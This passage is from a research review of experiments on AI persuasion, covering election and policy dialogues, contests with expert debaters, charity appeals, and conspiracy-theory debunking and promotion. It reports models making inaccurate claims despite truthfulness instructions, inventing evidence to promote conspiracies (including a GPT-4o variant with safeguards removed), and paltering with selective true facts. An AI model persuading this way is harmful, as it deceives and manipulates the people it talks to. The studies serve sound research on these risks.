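For the other December experiment, reported in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) recruited voters in the United States, Canada and Poland. Each participant rated, from 0 to 100, their preference between two leading candidates in a national election, then talked to a model randomly assigned to support one of them. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

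The researchers compared people who had talked to one model with people who had talked to the opposing model, without a control group. The difference between the two groups combines the effects of both models, so it is larger than the effect of either one alone.

| Country | Candidates | Participants | Gap between the two sides | Gap without facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Harris, Trump | 2,306 | 2.9 | not tested |
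| Canada | Carney, Poilievre | 1,530 | 10.0 | 4.2 |
| Poland | Trzaskowski, Nawrocki | 2,118 | 9.9 | 2.2 |

Some shifts were larger than the American average. Bailey and Torres (2025) note in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris.

The last column comes from a version in which the researchers told the model to avoid facts and evidence. This removed more than half of the gap in Canada and more than three-quarters of it in Poland. In Poland, the researchers also removed personalization, which made no reliable difference. Both results agree with those of Hackenburg and colleagues, who also found that information mattered a lot and tailoring mattered little.

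However, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* argues that banning a model from using facts may make it perform worse in general. If a voter asks what a candidate would do about hospital waiting times, the model has to avoid the question or answer it vaguely. Part of the loss in persuasion could therefore come from evasive answers rather than missing evidence.

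Lin and colleagues also checked the accuracy of the models' claims. Nature Asia reports that in all three countries, models supporting the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims. They did so despite instructions to be truthful. In an accompanying commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) suggest that an imbalance in the models' knowledge may be the cause.

In the United States, the less accurate model, which argued for Trump, was not the more persuasive one. Among people who talked to it, the share who said they would vote for Trump rose by 1.4 percentage points, while among those who talked to the pro-Harris model, the share who said they would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 points. The difference could be chance, and the two candidates may have differed in how many voters were open to them, so this is only weak evidence that inaccurate claims are not especially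 persuasive, though it agrees with the regression results.

The same researchers ran a smaller experiment with 501 people on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize some psychedelic drugs. Among the 193 people without a strong opinion, those who talked to a model arguing for the measure ended up 22.7 points more supportive than those who talked to one arguing against it. This gap is far larger than any they found for candidates, perhaps because most people had heard few arguments about psychedelics before. The two groups differed by 8.9 points on legalizing drugs in general and hardly at all on cannabis. These smaller differences suggest that people took in reasons about psychedelics and did not just become friendlier to drug reform.

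People who began with moderate views ended up far apart depending on which side the software assigned them, even though both models may have given true and relevant reasons.

### Newer models and the information prompt

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* tested whether the information prompt also makes later models more persuasive. Its two experiments, in August and November 2025, had 19,145 participants in total. Each participant discussed an American policy, either a federal minimum wage of $15 an hour or lower college fees for immigrants without legal status. In the August experiment, the researchers compared Hackenburg and colleagues' information prompt with a plain request to persuade.

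The figures below are percentage-point changes in the share of participants who took the model's side, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. They cannot be compared with points on the 0–100 scale.

| Experiment | Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| August | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| August | Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 |
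| August | GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| November | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| November | Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| November | Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |
| November | GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |

Across all the models, the information prompt was no more persuasive than the plain prompt. It seemed to help Claude and Grok a little, but most of those gains were small compared with their margins of error. It made OpenAI's models clearly less persuasive in August, and apparently did so again in November. In the November experiment, GPT-5 was the most persuasive model with the plain prompt and the least persuasive with the information prompt.

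To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations from 1 to 5 on each of ten persuasive strategies. How prominently a conversation used sources, evidence and numbers had almost no relationship with how much people were persuaded. Calls to action, such as suggesting that someone sign a petition, had the strongest positive link with persuasion, and GPT-5 used them unusually often with the plain prompt. The information prompt may have replaced a style that already worked for GPT-5 with one that worked less well.

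The model was less persuasive in conversations where it acknowledged uncertainty or trade-offs. This is the most worrying of the correlations for anyone who hopes that good arguments win, because a fair account of most policies has to mention their costs. But the strategies were not randomly assigned, and the listener's responses could have influenced which ones the model used. A model may mention trade-offs because the listener has just raised one, and suggest a petition because the listener already agrees. The human reviewer also agreed less closely with GPT-5.2 about trade-offs than about most other strategies.

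The benchmark rated how prominent the evidence was and did not count claims, so it does not directly contradict the finding on claim density. It also covered two policies, compared with 707 issues in the *Science* study. But it shows that asking a model for more evidence does not reliably make it more persuasive. A newer model given a plain request may already use as much evidence as listeners find helpful, so asking for more would leave less room for other things.

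### What a claim count can say about quality

Higher claim density can indicate a better argument. In the school streets example, the fuller reply makes the better case partly because it has more facts, and a persuader told to add relevant evidence might well improve the Hill Road reply. Listeners who change their views more after hearing more claims may be responding sensibly to a stronger case. Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that models could surpass elite human persuaders because they can produce information almost instantly. A later experiment tested this idea by slowing a model to human speed.

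But a model can also add claims without adding support. It could extend the Hill Road reply with the date the closure began, the number of pupils and the collision figures for the second-best school. The count would rise by three and the accuracy score might be perfect, but the reply would still omit the results from the other ten schools. Claims can also overlap. If a model cites a trial, a newspaper report about the trial and a politician who read the report, a fact-checker may confirm three claims that all rest on one piece of evidence.

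The accuracy score also gives a trivial error the same weight as an error in the main result. A checker can confirm that the streets closed and that collisions fell without establishing whether the closures caused the fall. Arguments often fail at this causal step, and judging it requires comparing the evidence with other explanations.

Selective use of evidence is even harder to measure, because a checker would need to know what the persuader left out, and most political issues have no complete, agreed list of the evidence. The models in these experiments had instructions to support one side, which favored leaving out evidence for the other.

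## AI against human persuaders on policy issues

The political trials mostly compared models with a control group or with other models. Adding human persuaders lets researchers examine what a model does differently when it persuades better than people do, and whether the difference lies in the quality of its reasons.

### Debates with a personalized opponent

In the best-known early contest, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people in the United States debate by text against either another participant or GPT-4. They varied three things, which gave 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 conditions with 50 debates each:

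- **Opponent.** The participant faced a human or GPT-4.
- **Personal details.** The opponent either knew nothing about the participant or received their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers told GPT-4 to use these details to make its arguments more convincing.
- **Topic.** People's opinions on it were typically weak, moderate or strong. An earlier working paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), gives an example of each: whether to keep the penny, whether to use animals in research, and whether colleges should consider race in admissions.

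Participants had one minute to rate their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5. The software then assigned the sides at random. Each debater had four minutes to make an opening argument, three to rebut the other side and three to conclude. Afterwards, participants rated the proposition again and guessed whether their opponent was human. Each participant therefore argued for one side and was also the person their opponent was trying to persuade.

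The table compares three kinds of opponent with an ordinary human who had no personal details about the participant. It shows the odds of the participant ending up with a higher level of agreement with the opponent's side. The last column converts these odds into a percentage.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval | Share of untied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal details | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% | 64.4% |
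| GPT-4 without them | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% | 54.9% |
| Human with personal details | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% | 45.7% |

The study's well-known 64.4 percent figure is easy to misread. It describes a comparison between two participants with the same starting opinion, one who debates personalized GPT-4 and one who debates a human. If their final ratings differ, the one who debated GPT-4 will be closer to the opponent's side about 64 percent of the time. The figure would be 50 percent if the opponents were equally persuasive. It comes from the odds of greater agreement with the opponent, which were 1.812 times as high against personalized GPT-4 as against a human: 1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 0.644.

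The 64 percent figure leaves out ties, which are likely to be common on a five-point scale. It is not the share of participants whose minds GPT-4 changed, or the share of debates it won, since no audience picked winners. In every condition except personalized GPT-4, participants tended to move toward the side they had been told to defend, perhaps because arguing for a position makes it more convincing. Part of GPT-4's advantage was therefore that its opponents did not make this shift. A simpler analysis puts the advantage at 0.36 points on the five-point scale.

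The original article also reported that GPT-4 was reliably more persuasive with personal details than without them. That result came from a calculation error, which Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues corrected in September 2026 in *Author Correction*. The personal details raised the odds by an estimated 48.7 percent, but the confidence interval runs from −2.9 to +127.6 percent, so the true effect could be zero. The researchers now advise caution about attributing GPT-4's success to personalization. The 2025 *Science* study, which had far more participants, found that personalization added less than half a point on average, so a large benefit seems unlikely.

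### Analytical style and good arguments

Salvi and colleagues also analyzed the text of the debates, partly with software that counts words in psychological and grammatical categories. GPT-4 scored much higher than the humans on analytical language and relied heavily on logical reasoning and factual knowledge. The humans told more stories, pointed out more similarities with their opponents and expressed more support and trust. They also wrote more, used "I" and "you" more often and were easier to read.

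Some of these differences come from the prompt. The researchers told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, and not to address its opponent directly unless the opponent did so first. GPT-4's style hardly changed when it had personal details about its opponent. If the details helped at all, they may have done so by changing which points it raised, as Salvi and colleagues suggest.

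The researchers attribute GPT-4's success to its ability to produce better arguments, but they did not have anyone grade the arguments. Word counts cannot replace grading, because the software measures how a text is phrased. Even if the Hill Road reply were rewritten in highly analytical language, it would still leave out the other eleven schools.

Participants recognized GPT-4 as an AI in about three out of four debates. Those who thought they were debating an AI moved more toward their opponent's side, whether or not the opponent was one. They may have found it easier to concede a point to a machine, or they may have guessed "AI" because the arguments were well made. The advantage of personalized GPT-4 remained after the researchers accounted for these guesses.

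The human opponents were at a disadvantage because they were ordinary survey participants with a few minutes to write, and many had to defend a position they did not hold. When Salvi and colleagues looked only at opponents who already agreed with their assigned side, personalized GPT-4 still did better, although the estimate was very imprecise. They suggested that later studies recruit people with experience in competitive debating or political campaigns.

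### Contests with experts

Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *This House Debates AI*, entered Llama 3.1 405B, an open-source model from 2024, in 100 debates with 20 experienced debaters. Five people rated each debate. The model won 51.2 percent of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters on average score. Raters generally gave it higher marks than the humans for presentation, such as clarity and confidence, but about the same marks for convincingness, evidence and originality.

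A much larger contest, with newer models, had a different result. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 listeners between October 2025 and May 2026. They released the study in June and revised it in November. In the first three of its four experiments, the persuader argued for a position on one of ten British policy issues, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age. The 295 human persuaders came from three backgrounds:

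- **Laypeople** from an online survey panel. Some were chosen at random, and others had won places through a four-round persuasion tournament.
- **Elite debaters** who had competed at world championship level. Each had about five practice conversations before the first experiment.
- **Professional canvassers** from a British fundraising firm. The 19 who argued about policy had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

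The experts could prepare in advance and competed for £1,000 cash bonuses. The AI models included versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini, all given the information prompt that had worked best in the *Science* study.

The software paired each listener with a persuader in real time without revealing whether the persuader was a human or an AI. The two took turns writing for a median of 14 minutes. To keep AI-generated text out of the human conversations, the researchers disabled copying and pasting. Human persuaders also could not type while waiting for a reply, so they had to compose each message on the spot. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

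The AI systems moved listeners 4.6 points further on the 0–100 scale than the elite debaters did, and about 6 points further than the canvassers did. The canvassers moved listeners about 7 points compared with the control group, so the AI systems' effect was nearly twice as large.

In the first two experiments, slightly more listeners dropped out of conversations with humans than with AI. When Hackenburg and colleagues recalculated the results under extreme assumptions about who had left, the AI systems were still more persuasive.

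The researchers then gave the debaters a coaching tool that let them practice against the AI that had beaten them, review how persuasive their own conversations had been, and see what the AI would have written at important moments. The debaters had never received feedback on their persuasiveness before. Coaching produced no significant gain, and the AI kept its lead. Seeing the AI's replies should have helped if the debaters had merely been unaware of a good technique, but it could not help them type several times faster.

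### Slowing the AI to human speed

To test whether speed was the reason, Hackenburg and colleagues added a version of the AI that wrote messages about as long as the elite debaters' and took about as long to send them. The targets were 51 words and 92 seconds. The delay was easy to program, but the models kept missing the word limit, so the software gave them a new target each day:

target = (*E* − *p* × *M*) / (1 − *p*)

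Here *E* is the debaters' average message length, *M* is the model's average so far, and *p* is the share of planned conversations already collected. If a model has averaged 60 words over the first 40 percent of conversations, its next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words, which would bring its final average down to the debaters' 51.

With these limits, the AI lost its advantage and tied with the coached debaters. Checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Listeners' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points. Their ratings of how well they felt understood and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by about half as much, and the AI seemed more human to them.

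The models' advantage in these conversations came from being able to say more. At equal length and speed, they were no more persuasive than well-prepared experts. This counts against the idea that they have discovered a persuasive technique that people cannot match, or that their individual arguments are much better than an expert's.

A word limit removes explanations, comparisons and answers to objections along with claims, so this doesn't show that the number of claims is what mattered. In the invented school streets example, the 49-word Hill Road reply would fit within the debaters' average, but the fuller reply, at 60 words, would have to be shortened. The persuader might drop the comparison with schools whose streets stayed open, or the extra collisions on neighboring roads, and either cut would make the argument worse. The slower AI may have lost its advantage partly because it had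 less room to make a good case.

### Why earlier studies found no difference

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, December 2025) combined the results of seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between models and humans. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favor, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

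As a rough comparison, if opinions on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, the average difference would be half a point. The top of the interval would be 2.3 points, half of the AI's lead over the elite debaters in 2026. The two results therefore seem inconsistent, although both differences are fairly small.

The age of the models is part of the explanation. Hölbling and colleagues searched for studies up to May 2025. Of their 12 comparisons, five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, four used GPT-4, and three used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The 2026 contests included models released at least a year after these.

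The format also differed. In seven of the 12 comparisons, participants read a single message, usually of fewer than 200 words. A person can take an hour to write such a message, so a model gains nothing from being able to write it in a few seconds. These studies therefore removed much of the advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues later removed on purpose, and both found something close to a tie. The debates with GPT-4 also fit this account. GPT-4 could write only a sentence or two at a time, and without personal details it did not reliably outperform ordinary people.

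Hölbling and colleagues found some direct evidence that format matters. When they analyzed format, model and subject together, models did better compared with human persuaders in conversations than in single messages, by about half a standard deviation. But they estimated five effects from only 12 results. The analysis also implied that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe, so its other estimates deserve little weight.

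About three-quarters of the variation between the 12 results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. An average close to zero can hide settings where models do better and others where humans do. The same caution applies to Huang and Wang's *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (2023), an older and broader meta-analysis of 121 experiments, which found many kinds of AI communicators as persuasive as humans overall.

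The newer result is better evidence about live text conversations with current models. The humans were more skilled and better prepared than those in the earlier debates, so weak opponents cannot explain it. But it may not hold in other settings. The listeners were paid to take part, and the human experts could not paste in prepared answers, as a real campaigner might. The persuaders were also strangers to the listeners, and someone a listener already knows and trusts could do better than either the AI or the experts.

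### Counting all claims and counting accurate ones

For the 2026 contests, Hackenburg and colleagues counted and checked claims much as in the *Science* study, but also included those made by human persuaders. Groups that made more claims persuaded more, and the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect across 13 conditions. In the original version of the analysis, the relationship was about equally strong among the human groups and among the AI groups. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the remaining difference between humans and AI was less than 1.5 points in either direction and could have been due to chance.

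The number of accurate claims accounted for 75 percent of the variation in persuasion, compared with 89 percent for the total number of claims. If listeners responded only to true claims, the accurate count should have been the better predictor, so this is some evidence that inaccurate claims helped to persuade people. The evidence is not strong, because with 13 data points the gap could easily depend on one or two unusual groups, and errors in the automated fact-checking would weaken the link between accurate claims and persuasion even if only true claims mattered. In the last of the *Science* experiments, only accurate claims were associated with more persuasion, which points the other way.

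As in the *Science* study, these are only correlations, and a debater who makes more claims than a layperson probably also argues better in other ways. The experiment with the slower AI is better evidence of cause and effect because the researchers changed the speed and length themselves, but they did not vary accuracy separately.

Listeners also rated how much they felt the persuader had lied to them. These ratings were almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate (correlation 0.05). Listeners had large differences in accuracy to notice, since some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. The weak correlation suggests that people in a 14-minute conversation cannot tell an accurate persuader from an inaccurate one by how honest it seems, though some listeners may have noticed errors without suspecting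 a lie.

### Why more claims might persuade

A persuader who makes more claims may give people more good reasons. One listener may worry about what the monarchy costs, while another objects to having an unelected head of state. A persuader who makes 37 claims is more likely to address both concerns than one who makes 12. This explanation fits listeners' reports that the faster AI taught them more and had better arguments.

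A second possibility is that listeners count arguments instead of judging each one, and take a long list as a sign of a strong case. In the *Science* study, Grok-3 made many extra claims but gained little extra persuasion, which is evidence against this being the whole explanation.

The claims may also arrive faster than listeners can evaluate them. Thirty-seven claims in 14 minutes is one every 23 seconds, and listeners spend some of that time typing. A listener who might have spotted a problem with one statistic after a minute's thought would by then have received two or three more claims. If so, persuasion would depend partly on listeners not having time to form objections.

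Listeners' ratings cannot show which explanation is right. People who judge arguments by the number of claims would also rate them as strong, and people who had no time to think of objections might too.

The near-zero correlation with feeling lied to fits the shortcut and overload explanations, but it does not rule out the first one. Someone who changes their mind because of a made-up figure for the cost of the monarchy is responding sensibly to a reason, even though they have been misled. Listeners may be fairly good at judging whether a claim would support the conclusion but unable to check whether it is true. In that case, more claims would improve people's opinions when the persuader is accurate and make them worse when it is not.

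A direct test would keep the length, speed and number of claims the same and vary how many of the claims are relevant. One persuader would give 20 relevant facts, and another five relevant facts and 15 true but irrelevant ones. If the second persuaded people equally well, most of the persuasive effect would come from the number of claims. None of these contests included this comparison.

### How long the effect lasted

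In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited the listeners back to rate the same policies again, a median of ten months after the first two experiments and five months after the third. The AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effects had also mostly faded.

Petty and Cacioppo's theory predicts that opinions last longer when people form them by thinking carefully about arguments than when they rely on cues. The decay could therefore mean that listeners had not thought much about the claims. But people also forget good arguments, and over ten months they hear the other side from newspapers, friends and politicians. A listener who reconsiders after hearing a good reply is reasoning well. The follow-up cannot distinguish these explanations because it recorded listeners' opinions but not which claims they remembered or what else they had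 heard. The decay does limit the practical importance of any single conversation, however good its arguments.

### Raising money for charity

The fourth experiment tested whether the AI could persuade people to donate money. Listeners received a £1 bonus, talked to a persuader, and then chose how much of it to give to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI persuader was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve.

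In the first version of the study, the AI raised 17.2 pence more per listener than a control conversation, and the canvassers raised 6.4 pence more. In the revised version, the AI was more than three times as effective as the canvassers. More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who donated gave more.

Facts about what a donation achieves are relevant reasons to donate, so the result is compatible with people responding to good arguments. The evidence for this would be stronger if another group had heard the same appeal with false or irrelevant facts. The canvassers also differed from the AI in speed, style and strategy, so the comparison does not show that the facts about impact explain the result.

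Listeners' own accounts also do little to explain why the AI was more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues asked them about seven ways a persuader might encourage donations, including emotional appeals, facts about impact, and getting people to plan how they would give. The AI scored higher than the canvassers on all seven, although it was instructed to use only one. It may have used the others anyway. But people who have just decided to donate may also remember the whole conversation more favorably, in which case the AI's success would have raised its ratings.

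When the listeners received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on how much they gave. A charity would still have the original donations, but if a political campaign persuades someone months before an election, the effect may be gone by the time they vote.

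## Dialogues for and against conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories make it easier to test whether persuaders do better when they are right, because most of the popular ones, such as the claim that NASA faked the Moon landings, are false. Researchers can therefore compare how persuasive a model is when it argues against a theory and when it argues for one. The contests over the monarchy or the pension age could not test this, because most policy questions have no side that is simply true.

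### Talking believers out of a theory

The research began with people who already believed a conspiracy theory. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into one sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers excluded anyone who rated theirs below 50.

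About 60 percent of the remaining participants then had a three-round conversation in which the model, given their reasons, argued against the theory. The others talked to the model about something neutral, such as whether they preferred dogs or cats. The conversations lasted 8.4 minutes on average.

In the results as first published, belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in one experiment and 12.3 points more in a second. In the first experiment, 27 percent of those who discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 percent of the control group. Belief fell about 6 points even among people who called the theory extremely important to their worldview.

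The researchers contacted participants from the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and found no detectable return to the old belief. Changes of opinion in the political trials faded much faster. People who change their minds about a policy probably keep hearing the other side, whereas someone who learns that a favorite piece of evidence is wrong may not come across a replacement. Costello, Pennycook and Rand, citing Petty and Cacioppo's theory, take the lasting effect as a sign that participants thought carefully about the arguments.

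In June 2026, *Science* warned readers about errors in the study. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the published analysis did not apply the screening rules as the article described, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The corrected data, released in September 2026, cover 2,044 believers with complete ratings and still show a drop of about 20 percent. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments. The figures above may therefore be slightly off, but the main finding looks solid.

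A professional fact-checker rated 128 of the model's claims, taken from example conversations about each of the main types of theory, and found 127 true and one misleading. The experiment therefore shows that mostly accurate arguments for a true conclusion can persuade people who might be expected to resist them, but not that inaccurate arguments would have failed.

The truth of the theory may have mattered. About 1 percent of participants, roughly two dozen people, named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret program of mind-control experiments. The conversations did not detectably reduce their belief in it. But the sample was small, and the model may have confirmed the facts instead of arguing against them, in which case participants had no opposing arguments to resist.

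### What changes believers' minds

Factors other than evidence could also explain the drop in belief. People might trust a machine to be neutral, or they might become less sure of any belief when asked to explain it.

The same three researchers tested several explanations in *Just the facts* (2025), which divided 1,297 people among eight versions of the conversation. The model still reduced belief when participants knew it was trying to change their minds, when they treated the conversation as a debate, and when the model kept its replies short. It also reduced belief when it offered only factual information. It failed only when it tried to persuade people without giving any counterevidence.

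These results suggest that facts were enough to change people's minds and that persuasion without facts was not. The second conclusion is less certain, because with only about 160 people in each version, the researchers could have missed a small effect. The model may also have failed partly because it seemed evasive, as it may have in the election experiments without facts. Neither problem affects the version that offered only information, which is the stronger evidence that facts matter.

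The effect does not seem to depend on people knowing they are talking to an AI. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI tool and others that they were talking to a human expert. They also varied whether the model used a humanlike conversational tone. Belief fell in all versions, with no significant differences between them. This counts against the idea that people change their minds because they think machines are neutral. It does not rule out deference, since people may defer to a human expert about as readily as to an AI.

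Appealing to people's values added little to the effect of fact-checking. For *Dialogues on Democracy* (2026), Hopkins, Costello and colleagues recruited 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 American election. One version of the model adapted its information to each person's claims, and another adapted its arguments to their values. Both reduced belief more than an unrelated conversation or a plain statement that the claim was wrong, and their effects did not differ significantly. Since both versions fact-checked the person's claims, the experiment does not show whether appeals to values would work without facts.

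Answering a particular person's reasons may help to persuade them. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* tested 789 Americans in the days after the assassination attempt on Donald Trump in July 2024, when some Democrats thought it was staged and some Republicans thought it was an inside job. A five-turn conversation reduced these beliefs more than a fact sheet did. Unlike a fact sheet, a conversation can address the detail that a person finds suspicious, but it may also simply contain more information. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, describes the aim of this work as countering theories before they become entrenched.

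One experiment does not fit the view that evidence alone explains why chatbots reduce belief in conspiracy theories. Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024), in *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks*, built a chatbot that asked people why they believed a theory and what doubts they had, without offering any facts. Belief fell significantly. It also fell when people wrote down their reasons or doubts without a chatbot, and it fell about as much when people wrote down their doubts about ordinary beliefs, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism.

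Some of this change may be regression to the mean. The researchers chose beliefs that participants had rated at least 6 out of 10, and people who give a high rating once tend to give a slightly lower one the next time, even without any intervention. The experiment had no group that did nothing, so it cannot separate this tendency from the effect of reflection. In the 2024 debunking study, both the treatment and control groups explained their reasons before giving their first rating, so writing out reasons cannot account for the difference between them.

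If reflection reduces belief, it does so for true and false beliefs alike, which makes it a poor guide to which beliefs are true. Reflection alone does not seem to explain the large changes in the debunking studies, and the best candidate for an additional cause is specific evidence against the conspiracy theory. But the model in these studies argued for true conclusions, usually with accurate facts, so the studies cannot show whether the evidence had to be true to persuade people or only had to look like evidence.

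### Arguing for the theory instead

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for and against conspiracy theories in four studies with a total of 3,996 American participants. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about and explained why they partly believed and partly doubted it. The researchers kept only those who rated their belief between 25 and 75 on a 0–100 scale, then randomly assigned a model to argue for or against the theory. If they had instead compared skeptics who heard arguments for a theory with believers who heard arguments against it, differences between the two kinds of people could have explained the results.

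In the first two studies, the researchers told the model to make the most compelling case it could and allowed it to invent evidence, whichever side it took. The first study used a variant of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, and the second used the standard version. In the third, they told the standard version to use only accurate arguments.

The changes in belief below are in points on the 0–100 scale. A claim counts as false if an automated fact-checker scored it below 40 out of 100.

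| Study | Model | Rise when promoting | Fall when debunking | False claims: promoting | False claims: debunking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| 2 | Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| 3 | Standard GPT-4o, accurate arguments only | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

In Studies 1 and 2, the models were not detectably more effective at debunking conspiracy theories than at arguing for them. Given the margins of error, debunking could have been up to about 1 point more effective in Study 1 and 3.6 points in Study 2. The standard model's safeguards made little difference, since it argued for the theory in 97 percent of the conversations where it was instructed to.

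One participant in Study 2 was unsure whether the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behavior. The model supported the idea with made-up evidence. The participant's confidence in it rose from 49 to 99, and by the end of the conversation they wrote about standing up to people in power.

Participants also rated the arguments for the theories as stronger, at an average of 4.11 out of 5 in Study 1, compared with 3.84 for the arguments against. They reported learning more new information from the model arguing for the theory and found it less adversarial. They rated the two sides about equally unbiased, even though one made more than twice as many false claims as the other. Trust in AI rose in both groups, and slightly more among people who had heard the case for the theory.

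Study 2 found similar differences in ratings, but the paper is inconsistent about whether they hold for newer models. An analysis pooling all four studies reports slightly better ratings for debunking, while the paper's summary states that people found the promoting side more informative.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that persuasive success closely tracks argument quality. In Study 2, the debunking model was no more persuasive than the promoting model, even though it argued for the true conclusion almost every time and its claims scored 87 for accuracy, compared with 67.5. Novelty may be part of the reason. Many people already know the official account of the Moon landings, so arguments for it may add little, while an invented document that seems to prove a hoax would be new and, if it were real, important. As in the policy contests, listeners may judge correctly what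 such evidence would support, and their only mistake may be not noticing that it is fake.

### Telling the model to be accurate

In Study 3, Costello and colleagues no longer allowed the model to invent evidence. They instructed it to use accurate and truthful arguments and to aim for both accuracy and persuasion. Debunking conspiracy theories was about as effective as before, but promoting them was almost two-thirds less effective.

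Part of the loss came from conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory. This happened in about 15 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote one. The researchers read 60 such conversations and found that the model often began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief in the theory fell by an average of 14.4 points in these conversations.

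The model was also less persuasive when it did argue for the theory. In those conversations, promotion had 64 percent of the effect it had in Study 2, or about 7.6 points. These figures roughly account for the overall result:

(0.85 × 7.6) − (0.15 × 14.4) ≈ 4.3

This is close to the measured effect of 4.6 points. Of the 7.3 points that promotion lost between Study 2 and Study 3, about 4.3 therefore came from less persuasive arguments and about 3 from conversations where the model did not take its assigned side. The paper's discussion attributes the drop mostly to the second cause, but by this calculation the first mattered at least as much. It may have mattered even more, because the model probably kept arguing for the theories with the most facts in their favor.

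For a fairer comparison, the researchers matched conversations in which the model promoted a theory with debunking conversations in which it would also have agreed to promote one. Promotion was still 3.1 points less effective than debunking, but the margin of error runs from almost zero to 6.1 points.

Invented evidence therefore seems to have helped the false side. In the political experiment with the "unscrupulous canvasser", by contrast, permission to lie did not make the model more persuasive. This may be partly because the prompt barely increased the number of false claims, but the topics may matter too. A model can find plenty of true evidence for either side of a debate about the pension age, but much less for the claim that the Moon landings were fake, so it gains more there from making things up.

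By contrast, the instruction to be accurate made the model little or no less persuasive when it argued for the true side. The instruction did not work by making the model say less, since conversations averaged 12.6 relevant, checkable claims in Study 2 and 12.0 in Study 3.

The accuracy instruction created a truth advantage mainly by limiting what the model could say. It did not make listeners better at spotting falsehoods. An observer can therefore learn more from a persuader's success if they know that the persuader has to be accurate.

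The comparison between studies is somewhat uncertain because the researchers recruited each group separately. Participants in Study 3 were on average 48 years old, about eleven years younger than those in Study 2. The researchers also did not preregister Study 3 separately, although they repeated the Study 2 design and changed only the instructions. A difference between the participants could explain the result only if it made people harder to persuade of a conspiracy theory without affecting how easily they could be talked out of one.

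### Misleading people with accurate claims

Promotion still increased belief under the accuracy instruction, but by less. Costello and colleagues found that even in the quarter of promoting conversations with the highest average accuracy in each study, belief in the theory rose by 10.7 points in Study 1, 11.5 in Study 2 and 5.1 in Study 3. The Study 2 increase was almost the same as the average for all promoting conversations in that study.

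The researchers call this paltering. The model can pick out suggestive facts, leave out the context that explains them, or put two true statements side by side so that they seem connected. To argue that the Moon landings were fake, for example, a model could say that the astronauts' photographs of the surface show no stars and that NASA erased its original tapes of the first moonwalk. Both statements are true, but a camera set for a brightly lit surface will not pick up stars, and good recordings of the broadcast survive elsewhere.

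The missing stars are almost worthless as evidence by Hahn's measure. Photographs would show no stars whether they were taken on the Moon or in a studio, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. A listener who knows little about cameras may expect real photographs to be full of stars, and so think the ratio is much higher.

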